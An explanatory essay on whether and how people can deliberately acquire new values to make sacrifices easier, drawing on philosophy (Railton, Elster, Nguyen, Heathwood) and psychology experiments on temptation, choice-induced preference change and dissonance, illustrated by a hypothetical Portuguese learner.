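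The condition can also concern morality instead of happiness. Railton contrasts two devoted husbands. John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Juan says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her means a lot to him. He gives no further justification until a friend presses him about needier people, and then he says that the world is better for having marriages like theirs. He acts from love, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

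Railton argues that the condition does not turn Juan's love into a means, because valuing something for its own sake depends on how it gives a person reasons, not on how strong or permanent those reasons are. Linda's needs move Juan directly, rather than through a concern for the good of the world. Railton writes that "contingency is not expendability." If a commitment had to override everything else to be genuine, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, since the two commitments will sometimes conflict.

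Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply to Railton that changing the agent's motives doesn't remove the problem, because the conditions that govern a relationship help make it the kind of relationship it is. This objection has some force between people. A friend who learned that the sophisticated hedonist's loyalty was conditional in this way might feel that she was on probation, and Railton himself leaves open whether love that depends on the lover's own happiness belongs in the happiest lives. But Portuguese is a language and can't be hurt by such conditions, so Ines would have to worry about this objection only if she were planning to become fond of the grandmother on the same terms.

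A condition on trying to acquire a value is different from a condition on keeping it. The tennis player would have abandoned his efforts to change if they hadn't helped him win, but it doesn't follow that he would stop playing at fifty, when he loves the game and loses most of his matches. Railton says that the sophisticated hedonist can try to keep his commitments subject to their condition, but can't guarantee that they will stay that way.

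### Did the rock star change her goals?

Soares's aspiring rock star made better music once she pursued it as a terminal goal, or for its own sake. But *Dark Arts of Rationality* uses "terminal goal" narrowly, to mean whatever a person wishes she were doing when she is doing something boring. Soares distinguishes these goals from the values someone would endorse on reflection, and he recommends adjusting only the goals because they are useful. So his musician may have learned to enjoy playing without acquiring a final value in the fuller sense. If she would swap the sitar for a drum kit that was as much fun and as likely to make her famous, she values the fun and the fame rather than playing the sitar for its own sake.

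He does argue that changing goals can also make sense in the fuller sense, using an imaginary agent with separate final goals. A powerful being called Omega offers to bring about one of them, A, without using any of the agent's resources. In return, the agent must replace A with a new goal, B, which it will achieve with less time and effort than A would have taken. The agent wants A to come about and doesn't mind who does the work, so accepting gets it A and leaves it more time and effort for its other goals. Other writers argue that a rational agent would normally resist such changes. Omega's offer is attractive because A is guaranteed, whereas the musician has no guarantee of fame.

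A sceptic could say that her goals never changed. At first she thought about stardom while she practiced, and she got discouraged because an evening of scales didn't bring her visibly closer to it. Then she learned to focus on the music. On this view, she plays "for its own sake" only as long as that is the best route to fame, and she would notice and lose interest if that changed, which is how people treat instrumental goals. The sceptic might add that when we look back on things we used to love doing, we often find that they served some broader need, and that our love for them faded when they no longer did.

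This simple explanation may be right for many hobbies, but it is less convincing for deeper attachments. In Schmidtz's continuation of Kate's story, her husband dies in a car accident, and her devotion to him no longer gives her someone to live for. If her devotion had only ever been a means to that, she should go back to looking for a husband as she did at first, when she used to say that there were lots of fish in the sea. She can't, because only he could now fill the place in her life that anyone suitable might once have filled.

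### If the relationship ends

Suppose Ines and her partner separate in her second year of Portuguese, and she doesn't expect to see the family again. Does she keep studying?

If she hands back the textbook that week and feels only relief, she seems to have valued Portuguese instrumentally all along. If better concentration or a liking for the class was enough to make her Tuesdays easier, she never needed a new final value. The account of why she wanted to value Portuguese would then explain only why people want to find their duties more appealing.

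However, what she does that week is weak evidence. She might stop because the language reminds her of Sunday lunch with the uncles, and still miss it badly. She might carry on because she has paid until June, or because she likes the man at the next desk. It would be more revealing to ask what she thinks she would lose by stopping if she could get her money back and still see her classmates. Even then, losing interest wouldn't prove that she had never valued the language for itself. Railton points out that affection naturally changes when a friend moves to another part of the world, and we don't usually conclude that it was a means to something else.

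If Ines does go on for the sake of the language, the value has outlasted its purpose and now conflicts with her others. The model of temptation gives some idea of the harm. On a Tuesday, the evening off has a considered value of 4 and a pull of 5. Suppose that the class keeps its pull of 7 but, without the family, is worth only 1 by the values she had before she started. The evening off totals 9 and the class 8, so she stays at home, but missing the class bothers her, which lowers the value of her evening by 7 − 5 = 2, from 4 to 2. If she had never warmed to Portuguese and its pull were still 1, she would have stayed at home without minding, and the evening would have been worth the full 4, so a change meant to make studying less of a sacrifice has made her evening off worse.

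She may still have been right to try. With the earlier numbers, the change gained her 4 each Tuesday and 4 each Thursday, after an initial loss of 100. If the relationship lasted fifty weeks after the change, she was 300 ahead when it ended. Losing 2 each Tuesday from then on, she would take 150 weeks to use that up, and the attachment might well fade sooner. If the couple had separated within the first twelve weeks, she would not have made back the initial loss. So she can reasonably accept the risk if she expects the relationship to last, but not in the first month of a romance.

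These sums are based on her old values. If she now thinks Portuguese is worth studying for its own sake, she won't regard an evening spent on it as a loss, and she may be grateful to have something left from the relationship. But her original reason for changing no longer supports what she is doing. The account can explain why she set out to acquire the value, but explaining why she keeps it requires something else, such as habit or the merits of Portuguese.

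By her original values, the best result would be to care about Portuguese wholeheartedly and stop caring once it was no longer useful. She may not be able to do both. Schmidtz suggests that Kate's career and husband give her so much to live for partly because her commitment to them no longer depends on how much they give her. An attachment she could give up at will might do her less good.

### Aims for an evening

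Game players seem to do something like this. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. Achievement players want the win itself, or the money or honor that comes with it. Striving players want the struggle, and take on an interest in winning to get it. Nguyen plays racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he enjoys it only if he tries wholeheartedly to win. An achievement player would accept free lessons from a professional, yet Nguyen thinks he could sensibly turn them down because they would make him and his wife unevenly matched.

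His best evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and funniest when they fail. In one, everyone wears a paper bag on their head and stumbles around trying to pull off other people's. The last person still wearing a bag wins, and the others try not to laugh while she works this out. Nobody would play for the glory of winning, but the game isn't fun unless the players try to win.

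Nguyen says that players take on such aims as "something like final ends". If so, dropping a value at once doesn't show that it was instrumental. Nobody keeps grabbing at bags when the party ends, but during the game the players weren't thinking about having fun as they grabbed. In *The opacity of play*, Nguyen (2021) also writes that striving players adopt the goal of winning "as a mere means". Schmidtz's distinction reconciles the two remarks, since the players choose the aim as a means to having fun and then pursue it for its own sake.

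Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, sets out another possibility, that players only pretend to care. A theatergoer's heart may race at the villain, but she doesn't run from the theater, so she isn't really afraid. Similarly, a striving player may sweat over a match but not do the things outside the game that someone who really wanted to win would do. Camp thinks the facts both sides accept don't settle whether the player is pretending. She prefers to say that the player's wish to win is real while it lasts, but she doubts that games are usually separate from the rest of life. For example, she dislikes Monopoly partly because playing it well shows that she can enjoy the ruthlessness it requires.

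Nguyen accepts that ordinary play is often like this. One of his critics imagines a rich friend offering a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the paper-bag game, which would make everyone more serious and spoil the fun. But Nguyen maintains that some players, especially in tournaments, become completely absorbed in winning. During a match they may behave exactly like achievement players, and differ from them only in what they do outside it. For example, a professional athlete who quits while she is still winning, because she has stopped enjoying it, was playing for the struggle.

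He also describes players who are absorbed most of the time but occasionally step back to check on the game. They notice that a beginner is miserable, decide to spare him, and return to trying to win. Ines could similarly ask herself each September whether Portuguese was still worth her evenings. She would then know when the value no longer served its purpose, though knowing might not make her stop caring.

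Games don't show that Ines could stop caring about Portuguese. In *Games*, Nguyen (2020) says that players can drop a game's ends in an instant, whereas changing a core value would take significant time and effort. In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen replies to Camp that games have a distinctive way of regulating which reasons pass between the game and ordinary life. A board game has rules and a moment when somebody has won, but nothing similar would mark the point at which Ines had finished caring about Portuguese.

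She could still use the method on Thursdays, by seeing how many pages of the novel she can read before reaching for the dictionary. She would care about the number for an hour and forget it by bedtime. She wouldn't need months of effort beforehand, or be left with an unwanted attachment if the relationship ended. But the game wouldn't help her at lunch with the uncles. It might not help much on Thursdays either, because she would care about the number only after she started playing, and when she has to start, the evening off still has a pull of 9.

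## What experiments show about felt costs and preferences

Ines is hypothetical, and the numbers for her Thursdays are made up. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out how many real people are like her, mostly through experiments that gave participants chocolate bars or art posters, or asked them to write essays about tuition fees.

### Does giving something up hurt?

A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one good thing means accepting less of another, as when a car buyer must choose between safety and a low price. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* summarizes research showing that such choices are especially difficult when they involve goals people value or consequences they fear.

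In *Emotional Trade-Off Difficulty and Choice*, Luce, Payne and Bettman (1999) ran three experiments to test whether the unpleasantness of trade-offs affects what people choose. Participants chose between options with better quality and options with some other advantage, usually a lower price. In the first experiment, the more emotional people found a particular kind of quality, the more they favored the option that had the most of it, regardless of what they had to give up. In the other two, people favored quality more when they stood to lose it than when they stood to gain it.

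The effect remained when Luce and colleagues took account of how much weight each person gave to quality. So people's emotions about safety seem to influence their choices in a way that isn't explained by how important they think safety is.

The temptation model needs something like this, but for Ines the discomfort has the opposite effect. The car buyer avoids it by holding on to safety, which he cares about most, while Ines avoids it by giving up the evening of study, which she thinks is the better option. A low price also isn't tempting in the way a sofa is.

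Hedgcock and Rao scanned people's brains as they made ordinary trade-offs and choices that included a decoy, an extra option that is clearly worse than one of the others. A decoy gives people an easy reason to pick the option that beats it, so they can avoid the trade-off. If trade-offs are unpleasant, a decoy should make choosing less unpleasant. Brain activity linked to emotion differed between the two kinds of choice, which fits the idea that trade-offs are unpleasant, though brain scans are only indirect evidence of how people feel.

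Séverine Toussaert's *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018) tests Gul and Pesendorfer's model more directly. Participants had to do a tedious task, and the temptation was to read a story during it. They ranked menus with and without the story. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, even though they expected to resist it. When Toussaert gave some of these people the choice anyway, nearly all resisted. Like Ines on her Tuesdays, they expected to resist and still wanted the temptation gone, and present bias can't explain that preference. Most participants didn't show this pattern, though, so we shouldn't assume that everyone who does the dutiful thing suffers for it.

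People may also settle such conflicts without comparing totals. Urminsky and Kivetz propose that when people must sacrifice one of their goals for another, as when the healthier food tastes worse, they look for a justification, and that having one matters more than how much is at stake. If so, Ines may stay home on Thursdays because she can tell herself that she has earned a rest after a long day at work. A stronger pull toward Portuguese would then help her less than the formula predicts, at least on days when she has a good excuse.

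### When the temptation fades

Gul and Pesendorfer treat the pull of each option as fixed. Myrseth, Fishbach and Trope (2009), in *Counteractive Self-Control*, found evidence that a temptation's pull can weaken when a person needs to resist it. They offered women leaving a gym a choice between a health bar and chocolate, and asked them to rate how much they wanted each. Some gave their ratings before choosing, and others just after choosing but before eating. According to Medical Xpress' *The paradox of temptation* (2009), the women who had yet to choose preferred the health bars, but those who had already chosen did not.

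The explanation the three psychologists give is that available chocolate threatens the goal of being healthy, so people's desire for it falls. Once they have chosen, the chocolate is no longer a threat and they can go back to liking it. The team tested this again with business students who were taking a boring required class. Students rated leisure activities such as parties and films, either while they could still drop the class or after the deadline. Those who could still drop it found the activities less desirable. (The second group were also further into the term, and may have been keener on parties for that reason. This can't explain the gym result, where the two ratings were only moments apart.)

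If the same thing happened to Ines on Thursdays, her felt cost would be smaller than the model implies. It evidently doesn't happen enough. With her original numbers, the pull of the evening off would have to fall from 9 to below 7 for her to open the novel. A drop like this also wouldn't give her what she wants, because it would last only until she made up her mind.

A related study suggests that some people rely on such shifts more than others. *Devaluation of Attractive Alternatives* (2024) looked at people in romantic relationships who were about to meet someone attractive. Those who wanted to protect their relationship but were bad at controlling their impulses tended to find the other person less appealing before they met. The first of its two studies had 190 participants. Participants weren't randomly assigned to be impulsive or devoted, so something else about them may explain the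 difference.

Psychologists have tried to produce such shifts on purpose. In one kind of computer training, people respond quickly to some pictures, such as healthy foods, and hold back from responding to others, such as unhealthy ones. Earlier studies found that, after the training, people valued the second kind of item less and chose it less often. Bissett and colleagues (2025) repeated one version of the training with three samples at three universities in two countries and found no sign of the effect, though other versions might still work.

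Mead and Patrick had more success with a simpler method. They found that people who put off a temptation consumed less of it, both at the time and over the following week, than people who tried to restrain themselves. Ines could tell herself that she'll have her evening off some other time. This would be much easier than learning to love Portuguese, and if she only wants to open the novel, she should probably try it first.

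### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate various products, let them choose between two of them, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the product they had chosen and fall for the one they had rejected. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort a person feels when her thoughts and actions don't fit together. Someone who has turned down a good toaster can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the toaster wasn't so good.

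If this is right, choosing to study might itself make Ines fonder of Portuguese and less fond of her evenings off. But Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the method can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, a flaw researchers had overlooked for more than fifty years.

Suppose 100 people rank some posters, and each puts one poster 7th and another 9th. This ranking is accurate for 75 of them, but the other 25 were careless and really prefer the poster they put 9th. Everyone then chooses whichever of the two posters they really prefer and ranks all the posters again, this time accurately. The 75 people's rankings stay the same. For the 25, the chosen poster goes up two places and the rejected one goes down two, a spread of 4. The average spread for the whole group is 25 × 4 / 100 = 1, although nobody has changed their mind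 about any of the posters.

Some researchers used a control group that ranked everything twice without choosing, and dropped anyone in the main group who chose the poster they had ranked lower. This doesn't help, because it removes the 25 careless people from the main group but leaves their counterparts in the control group. The average change in the 7th poster's lead over the 9th is then 0 in the main group and −1 in the control group, so choosing still seems to have had an effect.

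To find out how much this matters in practice, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking. The other half chose after it, so their choice couldn't have affected how they ranked. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, not a significant difference. The traditional analysis would have found a significant effect of choosing in the same data.

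In that experiment the students made many choices and knew they would get only one of the prints they picked, so perhaps they had little to rationalize. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would each get the print they chose. This time the spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent change in preferences had nothing to do with choosing, but the other half might have been real.

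Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind the critique is false as stated, though part of it can be rescued. They also noted that spreading occurs in experiments where people choose blindly, so their choices can't reveal what they already liked. But the two experiments with art prints don't depend on the theorem, and anyone who wanted to show that choosing changes preferences now had to use a better design.

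Johansson and colleagues (2013) tested whether choosing can change preferences. They showed people pairs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used a trick to make them think they had chosen the face they had rejected. In a second round with the same pairs, people chose these rejected faces more often than before, and they also rated them as more attractive when they saw them individually. Their existing preferences can't explain this, since they had originally preferred the other face. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items explicitly and found no evidence that choosing had changed their preferences.

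Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with about 50 participants each and 2,191 in total. On average, choosing moved preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that the result was due to journals publishing only successful studies. Although the studies were small, this is good evidence that choosing something can make people like it a bit more.

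It is less clear why. Lee and Holyoak (2024) discuss the possibility of value refinement, in which people work out more precisely how much they like things while deciding between them. If that is all that happens, a sceptic like Stigler or Becker could say that people are just discovering their tastes. In that case, Ines might discover that she likes her evenings off even more than she thought. If choosing instead relieves discomfort, she might come to like Portuguese because she gave up her evenings for it.

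### Arguing for higher tuition fees

To test whether people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort, psychologists also ask students to write essays in favor of something they oppose. Some students are told to write the essay, and others are reminded that they are free to refuse. According to dissonance theory, those who think they chose to write it should feel worse, because they can't blame the experimenter, and so should change their attitudes more. In many experiments they did.

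In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries to repeat this. They based their version on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people per group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most places the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees, and students had up to five minutes to argue for it. A third group wrote about something else.

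The students who were told they could refuse felt freer to do so, rating their freedom at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.44 among those given no choice. But average support for the policy was about the same in both groups, at 2.60 for those with a choice and 2.66 for those without. Both groups were more favorable than the students who had written about something else, who averaged 2.14. So writing the essay changed people's minds slightly, whether or not they felt responsible for writing it.

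The students arguing for the policy also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those writing about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who had a choice, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favorable to the policy, the opposite of what one might expect if they changed their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. This isn't decisive, because students reported their feelings after giving their opinions, and anyone who had already come round to the policy might have remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to settle this question, and they mention a simpler possibility, that the students thought of some good arguments and persuaded themselves.

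Several members of the team wrote a follow-up, *When replication fails* (2024), in which Sleegers and colleagues argue that much of the earlier research used too few people and that there are substantial reasons to doubt this method. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that dissonance doesn't exist. Five minutes of typing may also be too minor for people to need to justify it to themselves. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* covers research on people who have been through more, such as military conscripts and students hazed by fraternities.

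Ines already thinks Portuguese is worth her time, so she wouldn't be arguing for something she disagrees with. If students can persuade themselves a little in five minutes, she could try listing what there is to love about the language. But the list, like an article on the benefits of bilingualism, might only raise how much she values studying on reflection, without making her feel more drawn to it.

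### Enjoying a goal and keeping at it

Many studies have found that people stick to goals they enjoy pursuing. In *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* (2017), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach asked people about their New Year's resolutions. How much people enjoyed working on a resolution predicted whether they were keeping it, but how much they expected to benefit from it in the long run did not.

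Research on "want-to" and "have-to" motivation comes even closer to Ines's situation. People with want-to motivation pursue a goal because they enjoy it or find it personally important, while those with have-to motivation pursue it because of guilt or pressure from others. *Saying "No" to Temptation* (2015), by Marina Milyavskaya and colleagues, reports four studies of these two kinds of motivation. People with more want-to motivation were less attracted to things that would interfere with their goals, even in tests of their automatic reactions. They also met fewer obstacles, which helped to explain why they were more successful. Have-to motivation was not linked to automatic reactions, but people with more of it felt more temptation and met more obstacles.

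We would expect roughly this result if wanting to study made the evening off easier to pass up. The chapter *Attentional and motivational mechanisms of self-control* uses "self-control" for the effortful suppression of an impulse, and "self-regulation" for anything a person does in pursuit of a goal, including what comes easily or by habit. Ines exercises plenty of self-control on Tuesdays and would like to need less of it.

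People who reach their goals may need less willpower. *Goal attainment seems to be about avoiding temptation, not exercising willpower* (Jarrett, 2016) describes a study in which people who faced fewer temptations were more likely to reach their goals, apparently because they were less worn out. Using more willpower didn't seem to help. *Beyond resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) reanalyzed four datasets containing 32,049 reports from 559 people about their daily lives. People with more self-control experienced fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals, and were more selective about which desires they pursued. Both were associated with feeling better.

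These correlations have several possible explanations. People may enjoy a resolution because it is going well. Those with few conflicts may have come to want what is good for them, or they may keep temptations such as biscuits out of the house, which would support precommitment. Someone with a quiet home and regular hours might face fewer temptations and also enjoy themselves more.

In *For the Fun of It* (2016), Woolley and Fishbach tested experimentally whether enjoyment helps people stick to a task. They told some gym-goers to choose the exercise they would enjoy most and others to choose the most effective one, and the first group did more repetitions. High school students also worked longer on a math assignment when they had music, snacks and colored pens. But these extras presumably made the assignment more pleasant without making the students value math for its own sake. Caring about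 a goal correlates with sticking to it, and these experiments show that enjoyment helps, but neither finding shows that making someone care about a goal would make her sacrifices easier.

### Why people cling to their goals

People often stick to a goal when they would do better to switch. Psychologists have usually treated this as a mistake. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that it can be a sensible way for people with limited minds and changing desires to get things done.

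Holton and colleagues describe a study in which adults and children chose a goal and only then learned what each option would require of them. They tended to stay with their original choice, though they had not yet put anything into it. The best-known explanation for such stubbornness, that people hate to waste what they have already put in, does not account for this result. In another study, people working toward a goal kept receiving news about its value and that of the alternatives. As they went on, they paid less attention to good news about the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

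The review gives three reasons why this might be useful. Someone who decided in the morning to make lasagne doesn't have to keep reconsidering what to have for dinner. She is also less likely to notice the takeout place on her way home, or to want anything from it if she does. And a goal can motivate people when the reasons for having it are too distant or abstract to do so. A child who has decided to build a tower works hard at it and gets upset when it falls, though he may happily knock it down once it's finished.

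In the temptation model, ignoring alternatives would reduce the pull of the evening off, and getting satisfaction from progress would add to the pull of studying. There is some evidence for the first effect besides the studies of attention. In one experiment, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognize a word for a distraction from it, such as "basketball". The second effect is closer to what Ines wants, but less is known about it. Holton and colleagues say it is still an open question when and how goals become rewarding in themselves.

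If they are right about the benefits, Ines might get some of them just by firmly deciding to learn Portuguese, but she would also get the drawbacks. People can keep pursuing a goal after it has stopped serving the values that led them to adopt it, as Ines might if she and her partner separated. The review mentions a meta-analysis in which people who were better at letting go of goals had less stress and fewer negative feelings. But among people at risk of depression, those who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms, perhaps because depression makes people give up too soon.

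### Do people want new values for this reason?

No one in these experiments was asked whether they wanted to change. The gym-goers didn't set out to like chocolate less, and the students didn't want to support higher fees. So the results can't show why anyone would want a new value.

The best available evidence on people's reasons comes from research on personality. Most people would like to improve their personalities in some way, but few are particularly keen to become more honest or compassionate. *What's In It for Me?* reports four preregistered studies of why, with 252, 110, 303 and 301 participants in Britain. People saw less room for improvement in their morals than in other traits, and expected to gain less from improving them. They thought that being more moral would make them somewhat better off, but that becoming more intelligent or less anxious would do more for their happiness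 and goals. They did not consider moral traits harder to change.

These two benefits mattered more to people than having a more meaningful life, better relationships or higher status. This supports part of the account because it suggests that people judge possible changes in themselves by what they already want. It also fits the example of the comfortable man who could care more about distant suffering but has little to gain by it. But intelligence and sociability are traits, not values, and people may hope to be happier for many reasons unrelated to sacrifice. DeMarree and colleagues' research on attitudes people wish they had is closer to the subject, but it doesn't isolate this motive either.

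This wouldn't be hard to test with people who, like Ines, regularly do something they think worthwhile but don't care about for its own sake. Researchers could ask them how much it bothers them to give up the alternative, and how much they wish they cared about the activity for its own sake. Then they could take the alternative away from a randomly chosen half for a few weeks and see whether the wish faded, as the temptation account predicts for Ines at the grandmother's.

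The best-supported claim is that choosing something makes people like it slightly more. It is much less certain that their liking increases because they want to relieve discomfort. Researchers have hardly tested whether people want new values because their sacrifices would then hurt less.

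## When easing a sacrifice becomes self-deception

Ines could make her Tuesdays easier without learning to love anything. She could persuade herself that free evenings are empty, that she only potters about the kitchen and that the friend she rings never has any news. If she believed this, she wouldn't mind going to class.

In the temptation model, talking herself out of liking free evenings can work just as well as coming to care about Portuguese. She would notice the difference in August, when there are no classes and she has a month of free evenings. She could still enjoy them if she had come to love Portuguese, but not if she had convinced herself that they were worthless.

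### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Elster calls a preference adaptive if it shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it. In character planning, by contrast, someone sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. She acts on a second-order desire, whereas an adaptive preference comes from something more like a drive to escape frustration, which works "behind my back".

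Adaptive preferences and character planning both differ from getting the facts wrong. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, and still want the job. He may instead decide that the job wasn't worth having, which would be an adaptive preference. Or he may rearrange his life to make the most of his extra leisure, which would be character planning. Ines could likewise believe, falsely, that her friend has no news, or stop caring about the news. Strictly speaking, she would be deceiving herself only if she also knew the truth she was hiding, and Elster isn't sure that anyone does this. In the everyday sense, either would probably count as self-deception.

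### Telling them apart

Elster thinks we can usually tell adaptation from planning only by finding out how the preference formed, but he describes two signs of adaptation. People who adapt tend to overshoot and end up wanting less than they could have. They also usually lower their opinion of what they can't have, while planners try to raise their opinion of what they can. In a less than perfect marriage, a man who is adapting may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, while one who is planning may cultivate his wife's good points.

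Another sign is being free to do otherwise. If Ines wants to go to class and knows she is free not to, she can't want it merely because she has no alternative. She passes this test easily, since she could spend any Tuesday on the sofa. But Elster acknowledges that the test rules out only one kind of bad influence. Even a free choice can change what people like, so Ines might still have persuaded herself that her evenings were worth less to feel better about giving them up.

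His most exact test, which he proposes tentatively, compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. Write P₁ for her preferences when she has one set of options and P₂ for her preferences when she has another. Then there should be no x and y for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

Someone who loses an option may become indifferent between two things they used to rank, or start to prefer one of two things they used to rank equally, but they shouldn't reverse a preference. Elster imagines a free man who would most like to stay free, then to be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and least of all to be a guard there. Once inside, he would most like to be a guard, then to be free, and least of all to be a prisoner. Losing his freedom gives him no reason to prefer being a guard to being free. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment,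 and still ranked being a guard last, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-mastery.

Ines might fail this test without deceiving herself. Suppose she used to prefer cooking to reading in Portuguese, but after a winter of Thursdays with the grandmother she would choose the novel even if she were free to go home. Perhaps her preference reversed only because she found out what such an evening is like, and Elster welcomes changes that come from learning. He suggests checking whether the preference changes back when the circumstances do. If the grandmother moves to Porto and within a month Ines wants only to cook, she had probably just adapted, whereas if she keeps reading, she probably learned something. This is a rough guide, since addictions also persist.

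The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a harder case, in which a woman raised to obey her husband wants to have only obedient desires. She would rather not wash the dishes, but her wish to be obedient leads her to suppress this preference without noticing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses the example to show that Elster relies on more than one criterion to separate character planning from adaptive preferences. As in character planning, a second-order desire has shaped what she wants, but it did so without her awareness, and that desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with few options for independent women. The problem can't simply be that the process is unconscious, because people also get hungry without deciding to, and this doesn't make them less autonomous.

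Colburn instead asks whether an influence could still explain a person's preference once she knew about it. If it couldn't, the influence is covert and undermines her autonomy. The fox can't sincerely think both that the grapes are sour and that he believes so only because he can't reach them. Ines can't go on thinking that free evenings are empty if she sees that she believes it only because she has to give them up. But she could happily admit that she took up Portuguese novels to make her Tuesdays easier and has since come to love them.

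Another approach is to ask whether Ines's preferences fit together. In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that this is what distinguishes character planning from sour grapes. If Ines calls her own free evenings empty but envies her colleague's, and spends the week looking forward to a slow stew on Saturday, her preferences don't fit together. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) locates the mistake in the person's reasoning. A driver with a long commute has good reason to put fuel efficiency above an elegant interior, and he still has that reason if the efficient car is unavailable. He may have to buy the elegant one, but he shouldn't decide that efficiency never mattered much. Similarly, Ines's Tuesday class gives her a reason not to buy fish for dinner that night, but no reason to value cooking less.

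Ines's wish for easier Tuesdays is no reason to think more highly of Portuguese either. But if she tries to love the language by reading and speaking it, she may be disappointed, and then the attempt will fail, as it should. The fox called the grapes sour without tasting them, so he had no way to find out he was wrong.

### The pain as a warning

Even an honest change of values might harm Ines, because the pain of giving something up can be evidence of its worth. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people find out whether their values suit them by living with them. Boredom and misery are signs of a poor fit. When Nguyen started rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began looking instead for elegant climbs he could do with delicacy and control, and came home from trips happy. If he had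 found a way to stop minding the misery, he might still be working his way up the scale.

Ines could make a mistake like this. Suppose her free Thursdays keep her from exhaustion and are worth 12 to her, but she values them at 4. At present she takes them off and gets 12. If the pull of Portuguese rises to 7, she will study instead and get 8, which is 10 from studying minus 2 for the sacrifice she feels. She will think she has gone from 4 to 8 when she has actually gone from 12 to 8.

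The best reply is that such pain is poor evidence. Many people find it hard to refuse a third drink that they know will do them no good. If Ines has already thought carefully about why she minds her Tuesdays, she may learn nothing more from minding another fifty. But she should do that thinking before she removes the pain. She could skip a month of classes and see whether she sleeps better and is nicer to her partner. She also has a reason to try to enjoy Portuguese more rather than free evenings less, because she can still compare the two if she still enjoys a free evening.

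### Settling for what one has

People can also become satisfied by wanting only what they have, but it isn't obvious that this makes them better off. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, discusses an example from Dale Dorsey (see also Dorsey's "Preferences and Prudential Reasons"). Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final astronaut tests, or she can take a pill that will make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. She would want to remain a pilot only if she took the pill, and Dorsey holds that a fact can't count in favor of an action if it becomes a reason only when the person performs that action.

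Heathwood thinks other features of the story mislead us, such as our dislike of mind-altering pills, how long Faith has wanted to go into space, and how being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. So he imagines a man, Riesen, choosing between white and gray paint for his house. Riesen now prefers white but would come to prefer gray if he thought a little longer, and he will be happy with whichever color he picks. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that he should pick white at once, and that it would be a mistake to keep thinking. Heathwood finds this implausible, since it doesn't matter which color Riesen chooses.

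In Heathwood's other case, Steven has major depression and can choose between two drugs, either of which will cure him. One will also make him prefer cold weather, and the other will make him prefer warm weather. He doesn't care about the weather now, but he will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. He should obviously take the drug that will make him prefer the cold, even though he will have that preference only if he takes it.

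So it can be good for someone to come to want what he will have anyway. But Steven has no existing preference to give up, and Riesen has only a slight one, whereas Faith would give up an ambition. Someone could agree with Heathwood about paint and weather and still think Faith's ambition counts against taking the pill. How much it should count depends on how she should weigh her present values against her future ones.

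Ines is in a better position than Faith because her reasons for changing come from what she already wants. She can accept Dorsey's principle and still go ahead with the change. She would be more like Faith if she dropped the classes and took a pill to stop wanting to talk to the uncles.

Elster also doubts that satisfaction is a good measure of how well people are doing. In his example, people before the Industrial Revolution had simple wants and could satisfy most of them. Afterwards they had more, but their wants had grown so much faster that they were less satisfied overall, though none of them would have gone back. Anyone who judges only by total satisfaction must say that it would have been better if the Industrial Revolution had not happened. Elster disagrees because he thinks it is sometimes worth being more frustrated in order to have wants of one's own. He assumes these changes in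 satisfaction rather than showing that they occurred. He also admits that he can't say what makes a want autonomous, which weakens his argument. Colburn points out that it is circular to define autonomous wants as those left after removing the bad ones.

### Changing the circumstances instead

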